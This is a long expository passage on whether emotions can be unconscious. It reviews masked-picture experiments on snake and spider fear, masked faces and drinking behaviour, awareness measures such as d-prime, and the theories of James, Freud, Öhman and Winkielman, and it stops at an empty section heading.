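# Unconscious emotion: what experiments with masked stimuli show about affect without awareness

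## The question and the methods used to study it

Unconscious emotion is a supposed emotional reaction that the person having it does not feel. Since the 1990s, the debate over whether this ever happens has relied heavily on experiments that show people pictures too briefly for them to see. Two findings come up often. Öhman and Soares (1994), in *Unconscious anxiety*, found that people with a strong fear of snakes or spiders sweated slightly more when shown a hidden picture of the feared animal. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, found that thirsty people poured and drank more of a soft drink after hidden happy faces than after hidden angry ones, while their reported mood stayed the same.

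Psychologists file both results under "unconscious emotion". They are evidence for rather different things.

### Three questions under one name

The phrase "unconscious emotion" conflates three questions: whether the person failed to see the stimulus, whether they failed to feel the reaction, and whether the reaction was affect at all. In a single experiment, the answer can be yes to one and no to another.

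Affect is a positive or negative reaction to something, such as a recoil from a bad smell. Valence is the positive or negative character of a state or a stimulus. A smile, for example, has positive valence, and a snarl has negative valence. An emotion is a more specific affective state, such as fear or anger, usually with bodily, behavioural and felt parts. A feeling is the conscious experience of an affect or emotion. Researchers dispute whether affect has to come with a feeling, and some writers settle the question by definition. The emotion researcher Nico Frijda, whom Winkielman and Berridge quote in *Unconscious Emotion* (2004), reported that most researchers use "affect" primarily for the experience of pleasure and pain. On that usage, unconscious affect is a contradiction, so no experiment could find it.

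An affective reaction to a picture that the person really did not see is a case of unconscious elicitation, even if the person fully feels the reaction. The snake and spider experiment is an example, because the fearful participants also said they felt worse and more aroused in response to the hidden pictures. Winkielman and Berridge point out that studies using reports of feeling to prove that an emotion occurred cannot also show that emotions go unfelt. Such studies can show only that people sometimes do not know what set the emotion off.

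Unconscious affect is a much stronger claim. Winkielman and colleagues define it as a reaction that has valenced causes and valenced effects on behaviour but that the person does not feel, even on introspection. Several everyday cases do not meet this definition. Someone who is anxious for no apparent reason still feels anxious. Someone who angrily denies being angry may feel the anger but misdescribe it or not attend to it. A person who says an hour later that nothing happened may have forgotten.

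The question of whether unconscious reactions are emotional gets less attention than it deserves. A hidden face can change behaviour without producing an emotional reaction. It might, for example, bring an idea to mind that alters how the person interprets whatever comes next. Winkielman and colleagues argue that this kind of influence requires a connection in meaning between the hidden stimulus and the later one, and a smile has no obvious connection with lemon-lime Kool-Aid. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, mention a dispute over experiments with schematic smiling and frowning faces, where critics attribute the effect to simple visual features of the drawings, such as the curve of a line, rather than to the emotion the faces express.

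### James and Freud

The traditional view is that an emotion must be felt to be an emotion. The American psychologist William James gave a famous version of this view in *What is an Emotion?* (1884). He argued that the sight of a bear sets off bodily changes directly, and that "our feeling of the same changes as they occur IS the emotion". On this account we are afraid because we tremble, which reverses the common-sense order in which we meet the bear, are frightened and then run.

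In his main argument, James asks readers to imagine a strong fear, such as fear of a bear, and then take away the feelings of the quickened heart, shallow breath, trembling lips and weak limbs. He thought that nothing would remain except a cold judgement that the bear is dangerous, with no "mind-stuff" to make an emotion from. He admitted that some people, when asked to try this, said their own introspection did not support his claim.

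The theory also assumes that a person feels every bodily change, "acutely or obscurely", at the moment it happens. James gave a few examples and then treated the point as granted, but it matters a great deal for the later experiments. If he was right, a bodily reaction to a masked picture of a spider always brings at least a dim feeling. Otherwise, the body can react as it does in fear while the person feels nothing, and James would have to say that no fear occurred.

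Winkielman and Berridge read James as making feeling essential to simple pleasure and pain as well as to love or pride. But James limits his subtraction argument to emotions with a distinct bodily expression. He explicitly sets aside quieter pleasures, such as those of a pleasing sound or a solved problem, although he also calls these pleasures feelings.

Sigmund Freud gave the idea of unconscious emotion partial support at best. *Unconscious Emotion and Free-Energy* (Michael, 2020) compares two statements he made in 1915. In one, he says that awareness is essential to an emotion, while in the other he speaks freely of unconscious love, hate and anger. His account of repression partly reconciles them. A repressed idea continues to exist in the unconscious as a real structure, but a repressed affect survives only as a potential beginning that repression keeps from developing. On this strict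 view, the unconscious contains no fully formed emotions. Michael thinks Freud ruled out too much, and argues that a person can have an emotion, and even feel its bodily effects, without being conscious of it as an emotion.

### How to hide a picture

In backward masking, experimenters hide a picture by showing it for a few hundredths of a second and immediately replacing it with another. The hidden picture is the prime, the stimulus whose effect on a later response they want to measure. A single trial in the first drink study by Winkielman and colleagues ran as follows.

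1. A cross appeared in the centre of the screen for 50 milliseconds.
2. A happy, angry or neutral face replaced it for 16 milliseconds, about one refresh of an ordinary 60-hertz screen.
3. A different face, clearly visible and with a neutral expression, replaced that one immediately and stayed for 400 milliseconds.
4. The participant reported whether the visible face was male or female.

The question about the face's sex gave participants a reason to watch the screen without revealing anything about the hidden expressions. Each participant completed eight such trials in a row, all with hidden faces of the same valence, before receiving the drink or the mood questions.

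Öhman and Soares used longer timings. According to the textbook chapter *Fear, Anxiety, and Stress*, they showed a picture of a snake, spider, flower or mushroom for 30 milliseconds, followed by a 100-millisecond mask. In the unmasked condition, the picture stayed visible for the full 130 milliseconds.

The mask does more to hide the picture than the shortness of the flash, since people can often see a very brief flash on an otherwise empty screen. The visual system continues to process a picture after it has left the screen, so it matters how soon the mask appears. *Subjective and objective measures of visual awareness converge* (2023) explains that the mask interferes with the visual system's consolidation of the picture. Researchers therefore measure the interval from the start of the picture to the start of the mask, known as the stimulus onset asynchrony. Observers typically have little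 or no awareness of the picture when this interval is short, and are more likely to see it as the interval gets longer. In both emotion experiments the mask followed the picture immediately, so the interval equalled the picture's duration, which was 16 milliseconds in one and 30 in the other.

Experimenters cannot infer visibility from the interval alone, though. Schmidt and Biafora note that with some masks whose edges fit closely around the prime, most observers in one careful experiment got worse at identifying the prime as the interval grew, or got worse and then better. People also differ a good deal. Reporting only the timings therefore does not show that any observer failed to see the prime.

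### Measuring the reaction

The snake and spider experiment measured the skin conductance response, a brief rise in how well the skin conducts electricity. Two electrodes on the hand pass a tiny current between them. When the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action, becomes more active, it stimulates the sweat glands, and the salty sweat makes the skin conduct better. The response takes a second or more to appear, but it can be recorded without anyone having to speak, which makes it attractive for studying reactions that people might not be able to report.

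Skin conductance tracks arousal (how stirred up someone is) but not valence (whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant). The sympathetic nervous system readies the body both to pursue things and to flee them, and the sweat glands respond in either case. A lottery win and a near miss on the motorway can therefore produce the same trace. A larger response to a masked picture of a spider shows that the picture registered and mattered to the participant. To call the reaction negative, the experimenter needs further evidence, such as the participant's known fear of spiders or a rating of how unpleasant the moment was.

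Drinking can rise or fall from a person's usual level, but it doesn't show whether the person felt anything. Winkielman and colleagues therefore also asked participants to rate how they felt "right now, at this very moment" from −5 (unpleasant) to 5 (pleasant), and to rate their arousal on a similar scale. Their case for unfelt affect depends on drinking changing while these ratings do not, so it rests partly on a null result.

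### Measuring awareness of the picture

Researchers use two kinds of test to determine whether someone saw the prime. An objective test has right and wrong answers and is usually a forced choice. In the first drink study, the experimenters flashed a masked face, then showed two faces side by side and asked which one had been flashed. Participants were right 51.6% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Researchers who use objective tests take chance performance to mean that people did not consciously perceive the stimulus.

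Schmidt and Biafora argue that the task used to measure awareness must target the same feature that drives the effect. If the difference between a smile and a frown changes how much people drink, the relevant test is whether they can tell a smile from a frown, not whether they noticed a flicker.

A subjective test, the older method, relies on the person's own report of what they saw. In 1884, Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow pressed on their own fingers with slightly different weights and could pick the heavier one more often than chance, even when they felt no difference. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2024) describes how such reports fell out of favour after the psychologist Charles Eriksen criticised them in 1960. The problem is that they depend on the person's criterion, the amount of evidence they want before being willing to say "I saw it". After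 the same faint glimpse, a cautious participant may answer "nothing" while a bolder one reports a sighting.

Asking for degrees of clarity helps a little. Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard let volunteers make up their own categories for briefly flashed coloured shapes, and the volunteers settled on four. These became the Perceptual Awareness Scale, now the usual subjective measure. With the glosses given in *Seeing without Seeing?* (2008), the levels are:

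- No experience: the person did not see the stimulus.
- A weak glimpse: something was there, but the person had no idea what.
- An almost clear image: the person thinks they know what it was.
- A clear image.

Most of the arguments are about trials in which participants report only a weak glimpse. Someone who saw a flicker but could not tell a spider from a flower was aware of something, though arguably not of a spider. Researchers often count such trials as conscious perception, but Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2025) observe in *New methods, old questions* that the task-relevant feature may still have been processed unconsciously.

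For forced-choice answers there is a standard way to separate what people can see from how readily they say they see it. It is called d-prime, written d′, and it comes from signal detection theory. Take an invented participant who goes through 100 trials with a hidden spider and 100 with a hidden flower, and answers "spider" on 60 of the spider trials and 40 of the flower trials. The hit rate is 0.60 and the false-alarm rate is 0.40. The formula is

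d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Here z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so d′ comes to about 0.5. Now take a second participant who is much keener to answer "spider", with 80 hits and 63 false alarms. Judged by hits alone this person looks far more perceptive. But z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.63) is 0.33, and the difference is again about 0.5. The two can tell spiders from flowers equally well, and only their bias differs. Anyone with equal hit and false-alarm rates has a d′ of zero and cannot tell the pictures apart at all.

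A d′ of 0.5 is low, but over enough trials it is clearly better than guessing. Whether it indicates awareness depends on the approach researchers take. On the objective approach, Jimenez and colleagues explain, any d′ above zero indicates that the person was aware of the stimulus. On the subjective approach, the same d′ is evidence of unconscious perception if the person reports seeing nothing. Two laboratories can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same results. A d′ near zero is also inconclusive, because failing to detect awareness in a few dozen trials does not prove that there was none.

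### The main positions

Öhman holds that threats can start a fear response before, or without, the person seeing them. This is compatible with the traditional view, and Winkielman and colleagues count Öhman among the many scientists who assume that the resulting emotion is conscious. Winkielman and Berridge go further, holding that the reaction can change what people do without being felt. Gerald Clore disagrees with them in his essay "Why Emotions Are Never Unconscious", which treats feeling as necessary for emotion, though not sufficient. Stronger sceptics, including the philosopher Ian Phillips, treat conscious perception as the default explanation and want strong evidence before accepting that anyone perceived the pictures unconsciously.

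The sceptics disagree with other researchers about awareness tests, and better experiments could in principle settle that disagreement. Öhman's results and the drink results differ on whether a feeling was present, and the answer depends on how far to trust a mood scale that showed no change. The disagreement with Clore is harder to resolve by experiment, because both sides could accept that a masked smile changed how much someone drank and that the person felt nothing, yet still disagree about whether the process linking the smile to the drinking was an emotion.

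## Öhman's view: unseen threats can start a fear response

The Swedish psychologist Arne Öhman thought that fear starts before a person knows what there is to be afraid of. On this view, the brain quickly and crudely checks whatever reaches the eye for danger. If it detects a threat, it can set off sweating and a racing heart while conscious perception, which is slower, is still under way. A mask that interrupts conscious perception should then leave the fear response mostly intact.

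### The fear module

Öhman set out the theory most fully in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (2001), a review written with the American psychologist Susan Mineka. They propose that mammals have inherited a "fear module", a largely self-contained system that reacts to the kinds of threat that killed their distant ancestors. They argue that mistaking a snake for a stick is more dangerous than jumping away from a stick, so natural selection should favour a system that reacts quickly, even if it is often wrong, over a slower and more careful one.

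They also think the system arose in early mammals, whose main predators were reptiles, long before language or deliberate thought existed, so it cannot need either to work.

In Öhman and Mineka's account, the module has four properties. It responds to some things much more readily than to others. It starts automatically, whether or not the person wants it to or is conscious of the stimulus. Once started, it runs its course regardless of what the person believes, so someone with a snake phobia cannot end the fear by remembering that the snake is harmless. It also has its own brain circuitry, centred on the amygdala. Öhman and Mineka compare these properties to the symptoms of a disease, where no single one settles the diagnosis. The masking experiments mostly test the second property, automatic activation.

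In 1993 Öhman proposed that the brain can react to a snake the person has not seen because an early stage of vision picks out simple features, some of which can set off the fear response directly. The feature might be a wavy outline for a snake, or a hairy body with many protruding legs for a spider. There is a little evidence for this. People rate curved lines that converge on a point, like legs on a body, as more negative than the same lines in a parallel row, and V-shaped eyebrows are a large part of what makes a cartoon face look threatening. But people could see these drawings clearly when they rated them. In 2001 Öhman and Mineka still described the search for the right features as a research priority.

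### Why snakes and spiders?

Öhman thought people learn to fear snakes rather than being born afraid of them. He adopted the American psychologist Martin Seligman's idea of preparedness, according to which evolution has made primates quick to learn a fear of certain things and slow to lose it. Phobias follow this pattern. Researchers in London, Sri Lanka and Scotland had raters score, from 1 to 5, how dangerous the objects of 206 patients' phobias would have been before modern technology. Most of the phobias scored 4 or 5. Phobias of motorcycles are rare, although motorcycles are far more likely than spiders to kill a Londoner.

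Researchers study this with conditioning. They show a picture, follow it with an electric shock that the participant has chosen as uncomfortable but not painful, then stop the shocks and measure how long the picture keeps raising skin conductance. In a 1975 experiment by Öhman and colleagues, a single shock after a picture of a snake produced a lasting response, while five shocks after a picture of something harmless did not.

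One objection is that everyone grows up hearing bad things about snakes. Mineka and Michael Cook avoided this problem by using rhesus monkeys that had been raised in a laboratory and had never seen a snake or a flower. They edited videotapes so that the same frightened monkey seemed to be reacting either to a toy snake or to artificial flowers. Monkeys that watched the snake version became afraid of toy snakes, but those that watched the flower version did not become afraid of flowers. A second pair of tapes gave the same result with a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. The monkeys could learn that flowers signalled food, so they weren't simply ignoring the flowers. This is good evidence for preparedness, although it concerns what monkeys learn to fear, not whether they were aware of it.

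The human evidence is more contested. The psychologist Graham Davey argued that people arrive at the laboratory already expecting something unpleasant to follow a snake, and that this expectation produces the skin response without any evolved module. People do report such expectations. Michael Dawson and colleagues disguised a conditioning experiment as a memory test, and found that skin responses to pictures paired with shock differed from responses to the other pictures only after participants had worked out which were which.

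Öhman and Mineka reply with experiments meant to show that the fear response can persist without an expectation of shock. When Öhman and Kenneth Hugdahl told participants that there would be no more shocks, the response to circles and triangles stopped at once, but the response to snakes and spiders continued. Those participants may still have expected shocks, because Davey found that kind of expectation in a similar experiment that used a loud tone and a vibration instead. His participants went on expecting the tone and vibration after the snake or spider that had come with them, whatever the experimenter had told them. Anne Schell and colleagues provide better evidence. They brought participants back one or six months after conditioning, and some still sweated more at the snake or spider that had once come with a shock, even after they had stopped expecting one. This happened only in people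 who had learned with a half-second gap between picture and shock, so it gives the theory only limited support.

Masking is another way to address this dispute, because someone who cannot tell a masked snake from a masked flower has no obvious reason to expect a shock after one and not the other.

### The 1994 experiment

Before running their best-known study, Öhman and Joaquim Soares had to find out how soon a mask must follow a picture to keep people from recognizing it. In work from 1993, they showed people without strong fears a long series of masked pictures, varying the interval between picture and mask. They asked participants to guess what each picture was and say how confident they were. At intervals of 30 milliseconds or less, the guesses were no better than chance, and people said they were only guessing. Above roughly 100 milliseconds, people usually identified the pictures correctly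 and knew they had.

That left the question open for people with a phobia, who may be better at spotting what they fear. In visual search tasks, for instance, they find it especially quickly among other pictures. Öhman and Soares therefore ran a separate forced-choice experiment for *Unconscious anxiety* and found that the mask prevented recognition in both fearful and non-fearful people.

The main experiment had three groups: people afraid of snakes but not spiders, people afraid of spiders but not snakes, and people afraid of neither. All of them saw pictures of snakes, spiders, flowers and mushrooms, eight times each with a mask and then eight times each without one. The masked series always came first, so nobody could have learned what to watch for by seeing the pictures clearly beforehand.

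The snake-fearful group sweated most at the masked snakes and the spider-fearful group at the masked spiders, while the control group responded about equally to all the pictures. *Evolutionary Evidence*, a section of the textbook chapter *Fear, Anxiety, and Stress*, gives approximate values from the original graph, on a scale that runs to 0.4. The snake-fearful group's response to masked snakes was about 0.33, while the control group's response to any picture was about 0.05. The spider-fearful group's response was about 0.25 to masked spiders but also about 0.2 to masked mushrooms, and nothing in the theory explains why people who fear spiders would react to mushrooms.

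Using two fearful groups helped rule out other explanations. Everyone saw the same snake followed by the same mask, so a difference in brightness or flicker cannot explain why one group reacted to it and another did not. General nervousness cannot explain it either, because if the snake-fearful people were just jumpy, they would have reacted to the spiders as well.

There were few significant differences between the masked and unmasked series, and the snake-fearful group responded less to snakes it could see, at about 0.2. The fixed order of the two series makes it risky to conclude that conscious sight adds nothing to the bodily response. Skin conductance responses tend to shrink as people get used to a stimulus, and these participants had already been through the whole masked series when the unmasked snakes appeared.

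The control group raises a question about the evolutionary explanation. If evolution had given everyone an automatic fear response to snakes, people without a phobia should presumably have shown at least a weak one, and they didn't. Öhman and Mineka can account for this, because they hold that snakes and spiders need not trigger fear in everybody. Some learning has to come first, or the person has to be anxious already. But then the 1994 result depends on each person's history at least as much as on the history of the species.

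### What the participants said they felt

After each series, the participants saw the four pictures again, masked or unmasked as in that series. They said what they had seen and rated how negative, aroused and in control they felt. Most could not identify the masked pictures, but the fearful participants in *Unconscious anxiety* still felt more negative, more aroused and less in control in response to masked pictures of the animal they feared. Visible pictures affected the ratings in the same direction, usually more strongly.

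So these people were frightened, or at least uneasy, and the study is evidence only that a stimulus people don't consciously perceive can elicit an emotion. The paper's title is misleading because the anxiety was conscious and only the perception of the spider was unconscious. The results are compatible with James's view that every emotion is felt.

We cannot tell from the study whether some of the individual sweat responses occurred without any feeling, because the ratings came from an extra showing at the end of each series and not from the trials on which the electrodes were recording. A participant might have felt nothing on half of those trials and still honestly reported unease later. The design leaves this possibility open, but Öhman was not trying to show it.

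The ratings also help with the ambiguity of skin conductance. Öhman and Mineka accept that it rises with attention and interest as well as with fear, and they consider a faster heartbeat, activity in the frowning muscle and a stronger startle reflex to be better signs of fear. A rise in skin conductance alone could mean only that the masked spider caught the attention of people who care a great deal about spiders. The ratings make it reasonable to call the reaction fear because they show that the participants felt it.

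### Learning to fear an unseen picture

People with phobias have usually had their fear for years. Öhman and Soares also wanted to know whether they could produce a milder form of the same reaction in people who did not already have it.

In their 1993 experiments, participants first learned the fear from pictures they could see clearly. One group saw snakes and spiders, and received a shock half a second after one of the two animals but never after the other. A second group did the same with flowers and mushrooms. Then the shocks stopped and the pictures reappeared for 30 milliseconds each, behind masks that the experimenters had made by cutting up and reassembling pictures. The first group still sweated more at the animal that had come with a shock, but the second group no longer responded differently to flowers and mushrooms.

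Öhman's laboratory repeated this several times, first with snakes and spiders and then with angry faces, supposedly another ancestral threat. Philip Wong and colleagues independently found much the same with drawings of unpleasant faces.

In all of these experiments, participants saw the pictures clearly while learning, so they could have worked out that the snake meant a shock. The mask tested only whether an association they had already learned could operate without conscious sight. A more surprising claim is that people can learn the association even when the pictures are masked. At the time, nearly everyone who studied human conditioning thought this was impossible, because people seemed to show conditioned sweating only if they could say which stimulus predicted the shock.

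Esteves, Parra and colleagues (1994), in *Nonconscious associative learning*, tested the claim with faces. One group saw an angry face for 30 milliseconds, then a neutral face as the mask, and received a shock one second later. When a happy face came before the mask, no shock followed. A second group had the same training, but the mask appeared after 330 milliseconds, long enough for them to see the first face clearly. A third group saw only the neutral masks, some of which came with shocks. If the masking worked, these masks were also all the first group could consciously see.

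Afterwards everyone saw the angry and happy faces in full view, without shocks. Both groups that had received real training sweated more at the angry face. The group that had seen only the masks did not, so the shocks alone were not enough to make people wary of angry faces. A second experiment added groups that received the shock with the happy face, and they showed no measurable learning. Esteves and colleagues concluded that people could learn the link between an angry face and a shock without being aware of either the face or the link.

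In 1998, Öhman and Soares ran another conditioning experiment with snakes and spiders, pairing masked pictures with shock. Participants could have learned to fear the mask if the same one always followed the snake, so the experimenters let any mask follow either animal. The visible part of a trial therefore did not predict the shock. People trained on masked snakes and spiders still developed a conditioned skin response, while people trained on masked flowers and mushrooms did not. The response occurred both when the pictures were masked and when they were later shown in full view.

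Some support also comes from measuring attention instead of sweating. Beaver, Mogg and Bradley, in *Emotional conditioning to masked stimuli and modulation of visuospatial attention* (2005), paired masked snakes and spiders with either a burst of white noise or a harmless tone, then measured where participants directed their attention. Participants attended more to the animals paired with the noise than to flowers and mushrooms. In a second experiment, this bias depended on how unpleasant participants found the noise, and it did not seem to require that they recognise the animals.

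Öhman and Mineka explain these results by proposing that people in a conditioning experiment learn that a picture comes before a shock and, at the same time but separately, learn to fear the picture. The mask blocks the first kind of learning but not the second. Part of their evidence for two levels of learning is an experiment by Alfons Hamm and Dieter Vaitl, who measured sweating and the startle reflex while people saw pictures, one of which predicted a shock. The startle reflex grew stronger during that picture, as clearly in people who never noticed the connection as in those who did.

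The same experiment poses a problem for the masking studies, however. Conditioned sweating appeared only in the people who could say which picture predicted the shock. Of Hamm and Vaitl's two measures, only skin conductance followed conscious knowledge, and most of the masked-fear findings depend on it. Either snakes and angry faces are exceptions, as Öhman and Mineka believe, or some participants in the masking studies knew more than their guesses suggested. Researchers have long disputed whether the masks really hid the pictures.

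### Gut feelings

In Öhman and Soares's second 1998 experiment, all the participants trained on masked snakes and spiders, but they had different tasks. One group guessed after every trial whether the picture had been a snake or a spider, and was right 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. Another group moved a lever to show how strongly they expected a shock, from −100 (certain there would be none) to 100 (certain there would be one). Their expectations were slightly but reliably higher after the animal that predicted a shock.

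These people apparently could not see which animal was pictured, yet they had some idea of what came next. One explanation is that the unseen picture set off a conditioned bodily reaction, which they noticed. A person might feel a flutter in the chest and push the lever up a little without knowing why.

Katkin, Wiens and Öhman tested this idea in *Nonconscious Fear Conditioning, Visceral Perception, and the Development of Gut Feelings* (2001). They repeated the procedure and separately measured how well each participant could detect their own heartbeats. The good detectors predicted the shocks better than chance. According to Öhman and Mineka, the poor detectors showed no difference in what they expected. This pattern fits the explanation, but it is only a correlation, and people who attend closely to their hearts might also attend closely to the screen.

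Much of this fits James's view. The unseen picture changes the body, and the person's sense of that change then influences what they expect to happen. But James also assumed that a person feels every bodily change at least dimly, and the results fit that assumption less well. Participants as a group developed the conditioned skin response, but only some could use it to predict shocks. If the poor detectors reacted as strongly as the good ones, they may have had a small fear response without feeling it at all, but nobody established this. The lever recorded predictions about shocks, and a person can feel uneasy on every trial without being able to use that unease to predict them.

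### Guns and printed words

Two sets of results suggest that the unseen analysis of threat is less ancient, or less simple, than Öhman first proposed.

Anders Flykt conditioned people to visible pictures of snakes or guns and then tested them with masked versions. The conditioned response survived masking if the snake or gun in the trained picture pointed straight at the viewer, though it was somewhat stronger for snakes. When the trained picture pointed away, neither response survived. *Skin conductance responses to masked conditioned stimuli* (2007) also reports that responses survived for both biological threats and cultural ones such as guns, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people to fear them.

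Öhman and Mineka had Flykt's results when they wrote their review, and they made a partial concession. They suggest that years of films and news stories may connect a pointed gun to the fear system about as firmly as evolution connects a snake. That seems reasonable, but if ordinary experience can give a picture access to the fear system, then a response to a masked snake is no longer a sign of anything inherited, since adults have had plenty of experience with the idea of snakes too. The monkey experiments still support preparedness, but the masking experiments support it much less than they first appeared to.

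The other problem is harder for Öhman's view to explain. Van den Hout and colleagues, in *Masked fear words produce increased SCRs* (2000), used words instead of pictures. They recorded skin conductance while 41 people with spider phobia saw spider words, general threat words and neutral words, with and without a mask. Without the mask, spider words produced the largest responses, followed by general threat words and then neutral words. With the mask, spider words and general threat words produced similar responses, both larger than those to neutral words.

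Öhman's feature detector was meant to respond to the physical look of a threat without evaluating its meaning. But the printed word "spider" looks nothing like the animal, and none of our ancestors survived by reacting to its letters. For a masked word to raise skin conductance, the brain has to work out the word's meaning, or at least that the meaning is bad.

Öhman and Mineka's review, published the following year, does not discuss the finding, but it suggests a partial reply. They allow that features can come to signal danger through learning, so someone who has dreaded spiders since childhood might have learned to react to the word as a familiar visual pattern without fully reading it. This explains the effect of the spider words fairly well. It explains the effect of the general threat words poorly, because they had no special connection with these people's phobia and yet had about as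 large an effect when masked. The masked response to pictures had been specific to the animal each person feared, whereas the response to words seems to have depended only on their being threatening.

Some participants may also have seen a few letters, which can be enough to guess a short word. If they did not, the words are another example of an unseen stimulus causing a bodily response, which supports unconscious elicitation but counts against Öhman's detector. They also make it more plausible that a hidden smile could change behaviour just by bringing an idea to mind, without causing an emotional reaction.

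## Winkielman and Berridge's view: the emotional reaction itself can be unconscious

Piotr Winkielman, a psychologist in San Diego, and Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist in Michigan, make a stronger claim than Öhman. They think people sometimes neither see the picture nor feel their reaction to it.

Winkielman and Berridge claim only that some emotional reactions occur without feeling. In other cases people do feel the reaction. In one experiment they cite, people who were repeatedly shown the same meaningless patterns, too briefly to notice them, later reported a better mood than people whose patterns had not repeated. As in Öhman's work, they felt a reaction without having noticed its cause.

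Winkielman and Berridge also limit the claim to reactions that are simply positive or negative. They leave open whether unfelt fear could differ from unfelt anger, and they say that "unconscious emotion" in its strongest sense would require this difference. Their evidence is therefore about unconscious affect, although they titled their 2004 article *Unconscious Emotion*.

### Discounting a feeling

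The drink studies grew out of experiments with Chinese characters. Murphy and Zajonc (1993), in *Affect, Cognition, and Awareness*, flashed a smiling or scowling face just before each character and asked people to rate the character. Hidden smiles raised the ratings and hidden scowls lowered them, but clearly visible faces did not have this effect. Zajonc explained such results by "affective primacy", the idea that a first good-or-bad reaction takes very little processing and does not depend on identifying the thing.

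In Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore's alternative "feelings-as-information" model, a hidden smile makes someone feel slightly better, and the person mistakes that feeling for a reaction to the character. People should be able to correct the mistake if they learn where the feeling came from. Zhang and Winkielman (2026) describe in *How do Faces Influence Behavior?* a study by Schwarz and Clore in which people reported less satisfaction with their lives on rainy days than on sunny ones, unless they attributed their mood to the weather.

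In *Subliminal affective priming resists attributional interventions*, Winkielman, Zajonc and Schwarz (1997) warned some participants that hidden pictures might be affecting how they felt, and told them not to base their ratings on those feelings. In a second study, they gave the same warning and instruction about background music. The hidden faces still shifted the ratings. When the experimenters asked afterwards, participants did not remember any change in mood.

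This is some evidence that participants had no feeling to discount. It isn't conclusive, because people have to notice a feeling before they can correct for it, and they might miss a very faint one. The effect also changed with the experimental instructions, which is a problem for affective primacy, since that theory holds that people can't deliberately correct the early reaction.

Winkielman and Berridge themselves pointed out another weakness. The questions about mood came after the whole rating task, so participants could have felt brief pleasure at each hidden smile and then forgotten it. They might also have paid little attention to their feelings, or not bothered to report them. A better experiment would ask about feelings immediately after the faces, and would measure something more consequential than a rating of a Chinese character.

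### The first drink study

Winkielman and colleagues told 39 students that the experiment was about how biological rhythms affect reaction times, sensations and mood. The students first rated their thirst and hunger from 0 to 11. They then did eight trials of the male-or-female task with hidden neutral faces, which provided a baseline for each student's drinking and mood. In the next eight trials, the hidden faces were all happy, all angry or all neutral, depending on the student's group.

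After each set of eight trials, the students rated their mood and arousal and received a pitcher of Kool-Aid. Half did the ratings first and half had the drink first. They could pour and drink as much as they liked, and the experimenters secretly weighed the amounts. The experimenters also changed the recipe with each pitcher to keep the drink unfamiliar.

Across all the students, the faces had no reliable effect on pouring or drinking. An effect appeared only when the researchers took thirst into account.

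| Measure | After angry faces | After neutral faces | After happy faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poured, very thirsty (ml) | 37 | 58 | 79 |
| Poured, average thirst (ml) | 47 | 55 | 62 |
| Drunk, very thirsty (ml) | 12 | 29 | 46 |
| Drunk, average thirst (ml) | 23 | 27 | 32 |
| Drunk, not thirsty (ml) | 34 | 26 | 17 |
| Mood, very thirsty (−5 to 5) | 2.34 | 2.02 | 1.70 |
| Arousal, very thirsty (−5 to 5) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

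Very thirsty students poured more than twice as much after happy faces as after angry ones, and drank nearly four times as much. Those are the only statistically significant differences in the table. Their mood ratings were, if anything, slightly higher after angry faces, but well within chance. Mood was also unrelated to how much people drank. The scales did measure something, since mood and arousal ratings were clearly correlated.

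These numbers come from a line fitted to the whole sample, not from averages of separate groups. "Very thirsty" means one standard deviation above the average. We would expect about six of the 39 students to be at least that thirsty, and the experimenters divided the students among three kinds of face. The analysis also assumed that neutral faces fall exactly halfway between angry and happy ones, so the middle figure of 58 millilitres is not separate evidence that smiles make people pour more and scowls make them pour less. Winkielman and colleagues say that the sample was too small to test the two effects separately, although exploratory analyses suggested that they ran in opposite directions.

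The students then repeated the sequence with the opposite expression hidden in the test trials, and the faces had no significant effect. Winkielman and colleagues suggest that the students had become used to the faces, or that a reaction in one direction is hard to reverse. Either could be true, but they proposed both explanations after seeing the result.

### A single sip

In the first study, the faces did not change how students rated the drink, even among those whose drinking had changed. But the students rated it after drinking as much as they wanted, so the effect could have worn off by then or disappeared once they were no longer thirsty.

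In the second study, 29 students therefore took one sip from a small cup straight after the hidden faces, which were now only happy or angry. They rated how delicious and how sweet the drink was, how much more of it they wanted, and what they would pay for a can, from 10 cents to a dollar. They also rated their mood on a more detailed questionnaire, with 20 adjectives such as "excited", "scared" and "irritable". Some rated the drink first and others their mood.

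Students who rated the drink first would pay 37 cents after happy faces and 19 cents after angry ones. For very thirsty students in this group, the estimates were 38 and 10 cents. Thirsty students also wanted more of the drink after happy faces, about half a cup compared with a sip or two after angry ones. The faces did not change ratings of the drink's deliciousness or sweetness, or the thirsty students' answers on any of the 20 mood adjectives.

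The students who rated their mood first would pay 33 cents after happy faces and 34 cents after angry ones, so the price effect was gone.

This is a problem for the claim that behaviour changed while feeling did not. Ideally, the same people would report no feeling straight after the faces and then value the drink differently. Nobody in the second study did this on price. The people who rated their feelings immediately showed no change in price, and those who did show a change rated their feelings only after tasting and judging a drink.

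Winkielman and Berridge can reasonably reply that both groups saw the same kinds of faces, so any feeling strong enough to double what people would pay for a drink should have shown up in the group that rated mood immediately. But this reply depends on comparing two groups of roughly 15 people, and on the questionnaire being able to detect a very slight feeling.

Winkielman and colleagues think the effect was short-lived and wore off while people rated the 20 adjectives. But the feelings-as-information model also predicts that the effect would disappear. Asking people about their mood may lead them to notice a faint feeling and stop treating it as a reaction to the drink, much as thinking about the weather did in the life-satisfaction study. The order effect fits both accounts, so it doesn't show whether the reaction was unfelt or only faintly felt.

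The first study may offer better evidence. Winkielman and Berridge write that the faces changed drinking even among the students who rated their feelings immediately, which would answer the worry about memory. But the 2005 article does not give separate drinking figures for those students, and there were probably only about 20 of them across the three kinds of face.

### How a face could change the value of a drink

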